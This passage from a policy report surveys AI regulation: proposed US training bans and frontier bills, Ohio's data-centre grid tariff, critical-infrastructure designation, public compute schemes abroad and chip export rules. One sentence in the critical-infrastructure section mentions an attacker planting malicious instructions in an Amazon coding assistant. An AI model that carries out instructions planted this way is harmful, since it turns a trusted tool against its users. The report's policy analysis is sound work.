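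Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a blunter limit in March. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The moratorium would prevent newcomers from building clusters while letting existing owners keep theirs.

### Permission to train

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, immediately pause advanced AI, and establish a charter system to follow the pause. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules, so the Senate could prolong it, perhaps for years, by refusing to confirm the department's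 leaders.

After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, much as a utility needs a licence to run a reactor. The department would have complete access to the company's data centres and could change the definition of "advanced", according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison or be barred from working in the industry for ten years. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the "corporate death penalty".

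The ban might be more disruptive than the pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research and the ability to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. The sponsors' press release says today's models do both. If Reason, a libertarian magazine, is reading the bill correctly, customers would immediately lose the best current models, and a professor with a capable open-weight model on a university server would be breaking the law. Congress could narrow the definition, but the bill would then depend on the regulator recognising a dangerous trait in time.

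The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that the bill is needed because voluntary restraint has failed. It says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, but none has taken meaningful steps to honour those promises. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical advances and cost savings for families. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls for an AI agency and says he might accept a pause of several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The sponsors also want international agreements and export controls, but the American ban would not depend on them.

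### Three trainers

Three imaginary developers show how differently these texts would work:

- A leading foundry has spent tens of billions of dollars and has millions of customers.
- A start-up has trained one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of about $170 million. It has spent $300 million altogether and earned $20 million.
- A consortium of universities has used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, worth about $28 million, and plans to publish its model's weights.

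| | Leading foundry | Start-up | University consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report on new models and incidents | Report on new models and incidents | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, plus registration, a yearly audit and a licensed verifier; obey emergency orders | Report on new models and incidents; obey emergency orders | Nothing |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Join federal testing before release | Join federal testing before release | Nothing |
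| Secure AI Act | Register the model and give the NSA 21 days' access | The same, if the model is dangerous enough | The same, if the model is dangerous enough |
| SB 27 | Obey the research cap and waiting period; report compute use | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop; later apply for a charter | Stop; later apply for a charter | Stop; later apply for a charter |

The disclosure laws place a fairly light burden on the start-up. It has to write reports that a careful company would write anyway, and SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. Federal testing would be a bigger burden, because the Risk Evaluation Act makes no allowance for small companies and its fines start at $1 million a day. Two weeks of fines would exceed the start-up's lifetime profit, and three weeks would exceed its lifetime revenue.

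The consortium is exempt from most of the rules, but not from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which matters most to it. Under the act, it would need the same charter as OpenAI and would have fewer lawyers to help it apply. To avoid the pause, it would have to train a model less than half as large, with under 10²⁵ FLOP, but the ban on precursor traits would apply at any size.

The consortium's position is less clear if it adapts someone else's model. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later training the developer applies to an earlier model. If the consortium spent a few thousand dollars adapting an open-weight model that a Chinese company had trained above 10²⁶ FLOP, a strict regulator might call it a frontier developer, while a lenient one would say it had not trained the model. Congress could and should settle the question in a sentence, because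 most academic work on large models consists of adapting them.

### The industry's plans and regulatory capture

Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and King & Spalding reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by a federal agency, that most American stockbrokers have to join. It writes rules, examines staff and fines members. If Congress made membership compulsory for foundries, the body would in effect license them, and existing foundries would have a large say in the conditions.

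Dario Amodei went further in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He would also make a foundry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, the same idea as SB 27's waiting period. He opposes a general pause.

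David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes a regulator that serves the firms it is meant to control, often by keeping out their competitors. Compliance costs are the usual method. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could put a small rival out of business.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids that problem, since its expensive duties fall on companies that are already very large. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the spending thresholds, saying they spare smaller innovators from red tape. SB 27 is even harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would let start-ups do things that the foundries could not.

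Other benefits to the incumbents are more plausible. The FRONTIER Act would free them from several state regulators and make another sudden ban harder. Each very large developer would also choose and pay its own verifier, which would have some reason to be lenient to keep a rich client. The bill would protect the verifier from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe followed. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients turned out to be unsafe, but this safeguard would apply only after something had gone wrong.

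The charter system in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could protect incumbents most of all, even though its sponsors distrust them. Once the pause ended, the companies with the most experience dealing with regulators would probably get charters first. A company's position on a bill is therefore a bad guide to whom the bill would help. It is more useful to ask who pays the fixed costs and who decides whether a newcomer may enter.

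### Chances of passage

All the federal bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats won the November elections and will then control both houses. But Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of AI companies. Axios also reports, in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements.

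The FRONTIER Act, or something close to it, probably has the best chance of becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the bill offers the national standard that many Republicans want. That standard may lose it support among Democrats. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper (2026). If the new majority removed the limits on state laws, it would remove a main reason for Trump to sign. He may also dislike the emergency procedure, since it would restrict powers that his administration used in June.

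Compulsory testing is the next most likely. It has sponsors in both parties, and the administration already runs a voluntary arrangement that would become a legal duty. King & Spalding thought the Secure AI Act was unlikely to pass before this Congress ends, but expected its themes to return in 2027.

A charter system looks unlikely while Trump is president, unless an accident changes his mind. Wilkins reported in November that the bill was gaining momentum, but that it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would back it. The same month, Casar called a narrower "skinny bill" against self-improving AI a priority and said it might attract some Republicans. Self-improvement will be hard to define, because a strict definition would ban how foundries already work and a loose one would change little. Reason found that the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never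 defines it. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research.

SB 27 is the most realistic route to a limit on training in the near future because it does not need Trump's signature. The attorney general supports it, and the legislature has passed strong AI bills before. But a California law normally takes effect the January after it passes, and an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote in each house, so the April date looks very ambitious. California will also have a new governor in January, and the last governor to receive a bill of this strength vetoed it.

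## Data centres as regulated physical infrastructure

Every new training cluster needs a grid connection or its own power plant, so electricity regulators can delay a cluster for years without any law on AI. They treat the data centre as a utility's customer. The utility has to serve it on approved terms, but the data centre does not have to serve anyone. Oracle could complain to a regulator if a utility favoured Amazon over it, but a start-up that Oracle turned away could not.

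*How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) explains how state and federal regulators divide oversight of electricity. State commissions set retail rates and review their utilities' plans for new power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity and interstate transmission. A data centre that joins an existing local network usually deals only with the state. If it needs new high-voltage lines, it may have to wait for both state and federal regulators.

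### Connecting a large site in Ohio

AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023 because it was running out of transmission capacity there. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) objects that the utility did so without the state commission's approval. A utility with a duty to serve can therefore still make new customers wait when capacity runs short.

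In July 2025 the commission ordered AEP Ohio to end the pause and adopt a special tariff, or set of prices and terms, for data centres. It chose a settlement backed by AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, including Walmart, over a rival one signed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (PUCO, 2025).

The terms are in the tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026) and a guide for applicants, AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*. For a new 800-megawatt site, roughly the size of Abilene, they work like this:

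1. The developer applies with a specific site that it controls and pays $100,000 for a study.
2. Engineers simulate the grid with the new site on it. They check whether anything would overload if one line or transformer failed, and then if a second one did. The utility tries to finish within 60 days and to take applicants in order.
3. The developer has 60 days to sign two contracts. One makes it repay all the construction costs of its connection if it cancels or delays by more than a year. The other fixes its contract capacity, the amount of power it may draw.
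4. The developer provides collateral worth half its minimum payments for the whole contract, unless it has a high credit rating and a lot of cash.
5. Once the lines are ready, the site has up to four years to reach full power. The contract then runs for another eight.
6. Every month the site pays for a minimum level of demand, even if it draws nothing.
7. In an emergency, the utility can cut the site's power without asking the commission first.

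| Year of contract | Lowest contract capacity allowed | Demand the site pays for even if idle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 MW | 340 MW |
| 2 | 520 MW | 442 MW |
| 3 | 640 MW | 544 MW |
| 4 | 720 MW | 612 MW |
| 5 to 12 | 800 MW | 680 MW |

The bill depends on grid charges, which change over time. If they came to $10 per kilowatt a month, the minimum payments would be about $82 million a year at full capacity and $885 million over the 12 years. The developer could leave after the ninth year by paying another three years' minimum charges, about $245 million at that rate.

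The collateral would be about $440 million. A company with an A-minus credit rating and more than $4.4 billion in cash would be exempt, but a start-up would need a wealthy guarantor, a bank's letter of credit or the cash. The rule protects households if a customer goes bankrupt, but also makes it harder for newcomers to build a cluster.

Applicants cannot buy a quick grid connection. AEP Ohio (2025) told applicants in November 2025 that it had studied requests for a total of 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites. It could serve none of the sites before about the end of 2031, and a third of them not until about 2033. Even those dates depend on a new high-voltage line from Indiana opening on time.

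Developers had inquired about 30,000 megawatts. The radio station WOWO reports that they signed contracts for only 5,642 megawatts, in an area where peak demand from all customers has been 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts. AEP Ohio sees this as evidence that the tariff is working. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, says the 30,000 figure was speculative. Both could be right, and a six-year wait must also have deterred some developers.

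Some of these terms would be worth copying in a duty to rent out compute. A data centre operator that no longer needs all its capacity can ask AEP Ohio to reassign up to a quarter of it to another data centre, but may not profit from the transfer. A similar rule for chips would discourage companies from hoarding them.

The tariff also has a feature of the strategic-asset regime. Operators of mobile data centres must swear that they have no ties to a foreign adversary, though operators of permanent frontier clusters do not have to. AEP Ohio can disconnect a mobile site immediately if it believes in good faith that the operator lied.

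### Other states' rules

Ohio's minimum payments mostly cover transmission and distribution, because state law bars AEP Ohio from owning power plants. Virginia's rules also require minimum payments for generation. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that customers there with demand of 25 megawatts or more must sign up for at least 14 years and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution and 60% of their generation.

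Idaho's House Bill 911, which took effect in July 2026, covers new sites above 50 megawatts. Glosser explains that each needs a contract approved by the state commission and must pay for whatever the utility would not have built "but for the new large load". This payment rule is hard to apply when a new power plant also makes the grid more reliable for everyone else.

Glosser counted 27 states with bills on large electricity users pending in early 2026, and many of these bills will fail. Georgia's legislature considered a ban on passing data centres' costs to other customers but did not pass it. Texas made large users pay connection costs up front but rejected a separate tariff for them. In 2025 Texas also passed an emergency rule requiring new sites of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their use when the grid operator is about to black out other customers.

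*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists public hostility, changing state policies and the way utilities make money as complications. The last arises because the price-control formula lets a utility earn a return on what it builds, which gives it some reason to believe a developer's optimistic forecast.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to build, bring or buy the electricity for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades those centres need, even if the companies don't use the power. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to make backup generators available in emergencies. In July, according to EPA (2026), President Trump opened the pledge to governors,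 state legislators, developers and power providers.

In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies also guarantee that their energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs". This promises much more than paying their own bills. Suppose existing customers need 100 gigawatts of generating capacity and pay the market price of $100 per kilowatt a year, or $10 billion in total. New data centres then add 5 gigawatts of demand, and the shortage raises the price to $150. The data centres pay their full $750 million, but the existing customers' bill still rises to $15 billion.

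Something like this has already happened in PJM, the grid and wholesale market that covers Ohio, Virginia and all or part of 11 other states. Writing for an Illinois consumer group, Chilsen says in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (2026) that data centres added $29.4 billion to consumers' costs in recent capacity auctions. The group campaigns for lower bills, so it has reason to prefer a high estimate, but data centres do raise costs in these auctions. The economist Severin Borenstein warns in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that "pay your own way" is not a simple solution. Building new power plants along with the data centre would help, provided nobody was going to build them anyway.

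Klaus and MacCarthy think the pledge is a workable framework but will protect customers only if state legislatures and commissions turn it into detailed rules. Until then, a household whose bill goes up has no obvious way to make a signatory pay. North Carolina's governor and attorney general raised the same problem when Duke Energy joined in July, asking the company to make its promise enforceable (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge*).

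The House passed a ratepayer protection bill in September (Howland 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing. Like the AI safety bills, it will expire with this Congress unless the Senate passes it. Neither the pledge nor the state tariffs address who may use the computers in the data centres.

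### Federal rules on large loads

The Trump administration mainly wants data centres connected faster, and in late 2025 it directed FERC to make that happen. FERC's response in June 2026 fell short of what the administration had asked for, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC gave PJM and five other regional grid operators 60 days to defend their rules or revise them. One commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

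PJM soon tried to impose a tough rule on new sites of 50 megawatts or more. From June 2027, those that had not secured their own generating capacity would have lost power first when the grid was under strain, such as in a heatwave. PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for them in its auctions, which would probably have lowered everyone else's bills.

In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' powers and appeared to discriminate (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The second reason shows how well utility law protects data centres as customers, since a grid operator can't simply give them the lowest priority. Similar protection could cause problems if compute were regulated as a utility, because a cloud company with a strict duty to treat customers equally might not be allowed to put a hospital's work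 ahead of an advertiser's when chips ran short.

The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November, summarised in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM now wants to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, which would be useful, though the line from Indiana would still need to be built. Other operators proposed rules for sites that can reduce their power use or bring their own capacity.

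### The DATA Act and sites off the grid

In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, proposed the DATA Act, which would create a new kind of company called a "consumer-regulated electric utility". These companies would generate power for new customers, have no physical connection to the public grid, and be exempt from federal electricity regulation. Despite the name, they would lack the features that make a utility useful to the public, because they could choose their customers and negotiate prices with them.

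The case for the exemption is that a site with its own wires cannot overload anyone else's or leave households paying for a line that nobody uses. The developer would also avoid the queue for a grid connection. But the site would still compete with utilities for gas and equipment, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted in 2025 that the largest maker of gas turbines was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. The site would also need spare generators, because it could not draw on the grid when a generator broke down.

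A federal exemption might not be enough, because many states give one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity in an area. Ohio already lets a data centre stay on the grid but contract for less power by counting its own generators towards its needs, as long as it has equipment that instantly cuts its electricity use if the generators fail.

In terms of access to AI, the bill would mostly help companies that can afford to buy a power station along with a cluster. It would also weaken the government's position in any later bargain, because a grid connection is one of the few things a frontier developer badly needs from a regulator, and the regulator could in principle ask for something in return.

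### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

AI is not one of the United States' 16 official critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the president to add it. The sector the group proposes in *The Invisible Backbone* would include model developers, data centres, chip manufacturing and the platforms that deliver models to users.

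Designation as critical infrastructure would give the sector a lead federal agency, which would work with companies on security standards and share intelligence about threats. Companies would have to report serious cyber incidents. The government would also identify the most important companies and help them first. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* adds that designated sectors get security software and help responding to attacks, often for free.

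The group applies four tests from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): whether a sector provides some common function, whether its failure would do serious damage, whether existing rules are inadequate, and whether coordination would help. Its strongest argument is that failure would do serious damage, because many other sectors now rely on a handful of models and one compromised model could cause trouble in all of them at once. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running.

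Physical security would also have to cover the data centre's power supply. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the substations and large transformers that supply these sites often have little protection, and that losing one could shut down a site for months. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power.

Whether AI needs its own sector is less clear. In 2024 the White House declined to create sectors for space and the bioeconomy. It reasoned that space systems were already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI does have unusual risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights, and no regulator able to handle them. This answers the bioeconomy precedent fairly well, but the space precedent is harder to answer because AI is also spread across the economy.

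Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency would start a turf war. The Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead. Hayden expects frontier models to be covered eventually, perhaps under an existing sector such as information technology. A new programme, ANCHOR-CI, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which would be quicker. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, also expects some form of designation but warns that the current 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how well they work.

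The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites are the best evidence that data centres are military targets. Iranian state media called them blows against "the enemy's technological infrastructure". Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping copies in several nearby buildings. This helps when one building loses power, but much less when drones hit several. Jabbour describes an insurance platform in the Emirates that wanted to move its work abroad after the strikes but first needed a regulator's permission, because local rules require insurance data to stay in the country.

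The drone strikes support a narrower case for planning, since an American designation would not have stopped them and the sites were outside the United States. Besides arranging the emergency permission to move data that Jabbour wants, a lead agency could decide in advance whose work to restore first if capacity ran short. That decision would directly affect access by determining which customers got compute in a crisis and which had to wait.

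### Land and permits in return for security

Designation helps companies and requires little of them, but the government can also attach conditions to its help. The Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", places where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would offer federal land, faster permits, help with financing new power plants and Defense Production Act priority for turbines and transformers. In return, developers would have to protect their models against the most capable foreign spies.

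The proposal would give foundries a commercial reason to pay for security. A company that spends a year securing its data centre falls behind its rivals, unless the proposal also gets it electricity a year sooner. But the incentive works only while power is scarce, and only for companies that want to build in a zone.

President Biden had ordered a version of this in January 2025. His order offered federal sites to AI developers, who had to use clean energy and accept security requirements that the Institute for Progress considered too weak. Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one focused on faster permits.

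Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has identified 16 of its sites as suitable for data centres and wants data centres operating at some of them by the end of 2027. At Portsmouth, Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium, SoftBank and its affiliate SB Energy plan 10 gigawatts of data centres and an equal amount of new generating capacity, nearly all of it gas-fired. SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines it is developing with AEP Ohio. In April, a data centre in Richmond, Virginia, became the first to join a federal programme that sets agencies a timetable for permits.

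According to the trade publication, Washington now treats data centres as "strategic infrastructure". The term fits the help they get well enough, but the conditions look more like utility regulation because they are largely about who pays for power lines.

None of these bargains is known to include a duty to share compute. Leases may contain unannounced terms, but a company that had agreed to set aside chips for universities would probably have advertised it. Biden's order came closest by telling officials to choose at least one proposal from a consortium of small or medium-sized organisations if a qualified one applied. That might have given some newcomers their own cluster, but it would not have required any company to share its own.

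The government has chosen not to ask for compute, though it could do so as easily as it asks for transmission lines, or as Congress once asked the railways for cheap rates. At Portsmouth, 1% of the planned capacity would be 100 megawatts, enough to run more than 40,000 chips like those at Abilene. Requiring that much would burden the developer far less than waiting years for a grid connection, and the requirement would be much easier to write into a lease before construction than to impose on a finished site.

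## How other governments treat AI compute

The European Union plans to buy a guaranteed share of the computing time at large private AI sites. The US government has not asked for such a share. Other governments offer free supercomputer time, vouchers or subsidised rental.

| | Who owns the large clusters? | Who may train on them? | Who gets public compute, and at what price? | What can the state forbid? |
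|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies, many of them American; public bodies own the supercomputers | Anyone who can pay, but developers must report the largest models | Researchers and small firms, often free; tenders will set gigafactory prices | Sale of models that break the AI Act; some foreign access to gigafactories |
| Britain | Companies; the state funds research machines | Anyone who can pay | Researchers and some small firms, free if their application succeeds | Takeovers of AI and data-centre companies |
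| China | Technology companies, state telecoms operators and local governments | Companies, without a licence for internal research | Firms with local vouchers, at roughly half price | Unapproved public AI services; foreign chips in state-funded sites; some technology exports |
| India | Private cloud companies | Anyone who can pay; the state picks who gets the biggest subsidised blocks | Start-ups, universities and agencies, at about 70 US cents per chip-hour | Online content, but it does not license models |
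| United Arab Emirates | State-linked companies with American partners | Tenants acceptable to Abu Dhabi and Washington | No comparable price list; state institutes publish some models | Nearly anything at state-linked sites |

### Ownership and permission to train

In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute, China 14% and the EU less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's site in Indiana.

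A cluster's location does not determine who controls it. If OpenAI's cloud partners build a data centre in Britain, the British government can tax and inspect it but does not automatically control the models inside. In the Emirates, the state has much closer ties to the owner. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the company behind a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the first gigawatt.

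China mixes state planning with private ownership. In 2022 its planners chose eight regions as national computing hubs, partly to move work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap power. Alibaba and other private companies still own many of the clusters.

None of these governments is known to require a licence for a training run. Developers are limited instead by money, electricity and chips, so public compute matters most to those who lack all three.

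### Public compute and its price

India's scheme is the closest to a utility. The government invited cloud companies to bid and asked the other bidders to match the lowest price for each type of chip. It pays up to 40% of an eligible customer's bill. After the subsidy, a chip costs about 65 rupees an hour on average. By early 2026 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips of various kinds, and the government had promised 20,000 more.

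The biggest allocations go to companies the government selects. The start-up Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s for six months after it was chosen to build an Indian foundation model. That is up to 18 million chip-hours, about a quarter of what a 10²⁶-FLOP training run needs and more than six times the 2.788 million hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model (cited in Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A rival start-up can get the subsidised price but cannot demand an allocation of that size.

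The British government provides compute for free, but has less of it. Its largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, and researchers and small firms compete for time on it. A 10²⁶-FLOP training run would take about a year and a half, even using the whole machine. The government has promised to expand its public research compute twentyfold by 2030.

Chinese cities subsidise companies that buy AI compute. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year in training vouchers, which cover half of an eligible company's bill, or 60% for a start-up. But in 2025 the central government told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Together, these policies create demand for Chinese chips, and developers may have to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's.

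The EU has set up 19 "AI factories", support centres built around public supercomputers, where start-ups and small firms can get free computing time. In 2024 it awarded four companies a total of 8 million chip-hours on older machines. Each company received fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek used for its training run, and on slower chips.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's next step is much bigger. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) of EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its partner states buy supercomputers, describe seven "AI gigafactories" costing at least €4–5 billion each. Four medium sites would each start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalent chips and grow to 75,000. Three large ones would each grow from 40,000 to 100,000. Fully built, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips in total, about 60% of what Abilene has now.

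Nobody has won a contract yet. Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026, and bids for the medium sites close on 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Winners will have up to 18 months to start operating, and later expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

Private consortia will pay for the sites, and public bodies will buy computing time over five years. For the first phase of a large site, the EU will spend €200 million and the participating states will spend at least as much. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, that minimum of €400 million would buy 200 million chip-hours, enough to run about 4,600 of the 40,000 chips continuously for five years. Commercial customers would use nearly all the remaining capacity.

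The pricing rule is better than a cap on the price of a chip-hour. When a site expands, the public price for a standard amount of computing performance must stay the same or fall, so public customers would keep benefiting from faster chips, though not necessarily from better software.

A researcher may still have trouble training a large model, because thousands of chips have to be free at once. The operator must try to provide them in a single block, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement.

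The same sites would also be strategic assets. A company under EU control must lead each consortium, core operating data must stay in the EU, and a public board must approve major changes of ownership. The operator must screen every user. A university in Lisbon would presumably pass easily, but a deal with a non-EU company that raised security concerns would need the board's approval first. The screening covers even the chips that an American cloud company rents and resells, although most of the other sovereignty conditions don't apply to that company.

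The gigafactories would also have no general duty to serve. They may start with a few large customers, as long as they have a plan for attracting more. They will probably depend on American hardware. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* reports that the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure it.

### What each state can forbid

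The European Commission has the clearest legal power over finished models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, so the developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

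If a developer fails to comply, the Commission can order it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The compute threshold is a tenth of the most common American one, and a training run that reaches it costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the American bills would not cover a university consortium that trained a 2 × 10²⁵-FLOP model, but the consortium would have to comply with the European rules if it published the model in Europe.

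Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. A 2021 law lets ministers block or reverse takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. In 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, which gives them government support in emergencies.

India's technology ministry took a stricter approach in March 2024, telling platforms to get permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks.

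In China, companies must undergo a security assessment and register before they offer most generative AI services to the public. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that these technologies also include chip design and large computing clusters.

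China's proposed export controls would ban the export of some technology. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents used in defence. Exporters of other listed technology would need a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

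China's draft rules would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But a company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

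If officials were slow to grant those simplified licences to new open-weight models, an American monopoly on frontier AI could last longer outside China. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about a similar measure, limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final rules arrive, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

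### What US export rules let foreigners buy

A government that wants a large cluster usually needs American chips, so US export rules limit all these programmes. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries' purchases, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration formally scrapped it in November 2026, in a rule that also introduced several new restrictions.

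Operators in Germany, Britain or India can now generally buy advanced chips without a licence, but Gulf operators need one. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, in force since 19 November, extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Officials think smugglers are unusually likely to divert chips from these countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, so Microsoft could fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company.

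Chinese companies face the tightest limits. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), they can buy some less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers, and the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could not freely buy advanced chips either, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

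That left renting, which the November rule also restricts. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing performance. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. That many chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year, so a 10²⁶-FLOP model would take about a decade.

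Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. They must also investigate who ultimately owns their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Unlike common carriers, these data centres may have a duty to turn customers away.

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to evade limits on physical shipments. China has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The United States restricts remote use of its chips, while China would allow remote use of its models but restrict transfers of the technology behind them.

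### A coalition of democracies

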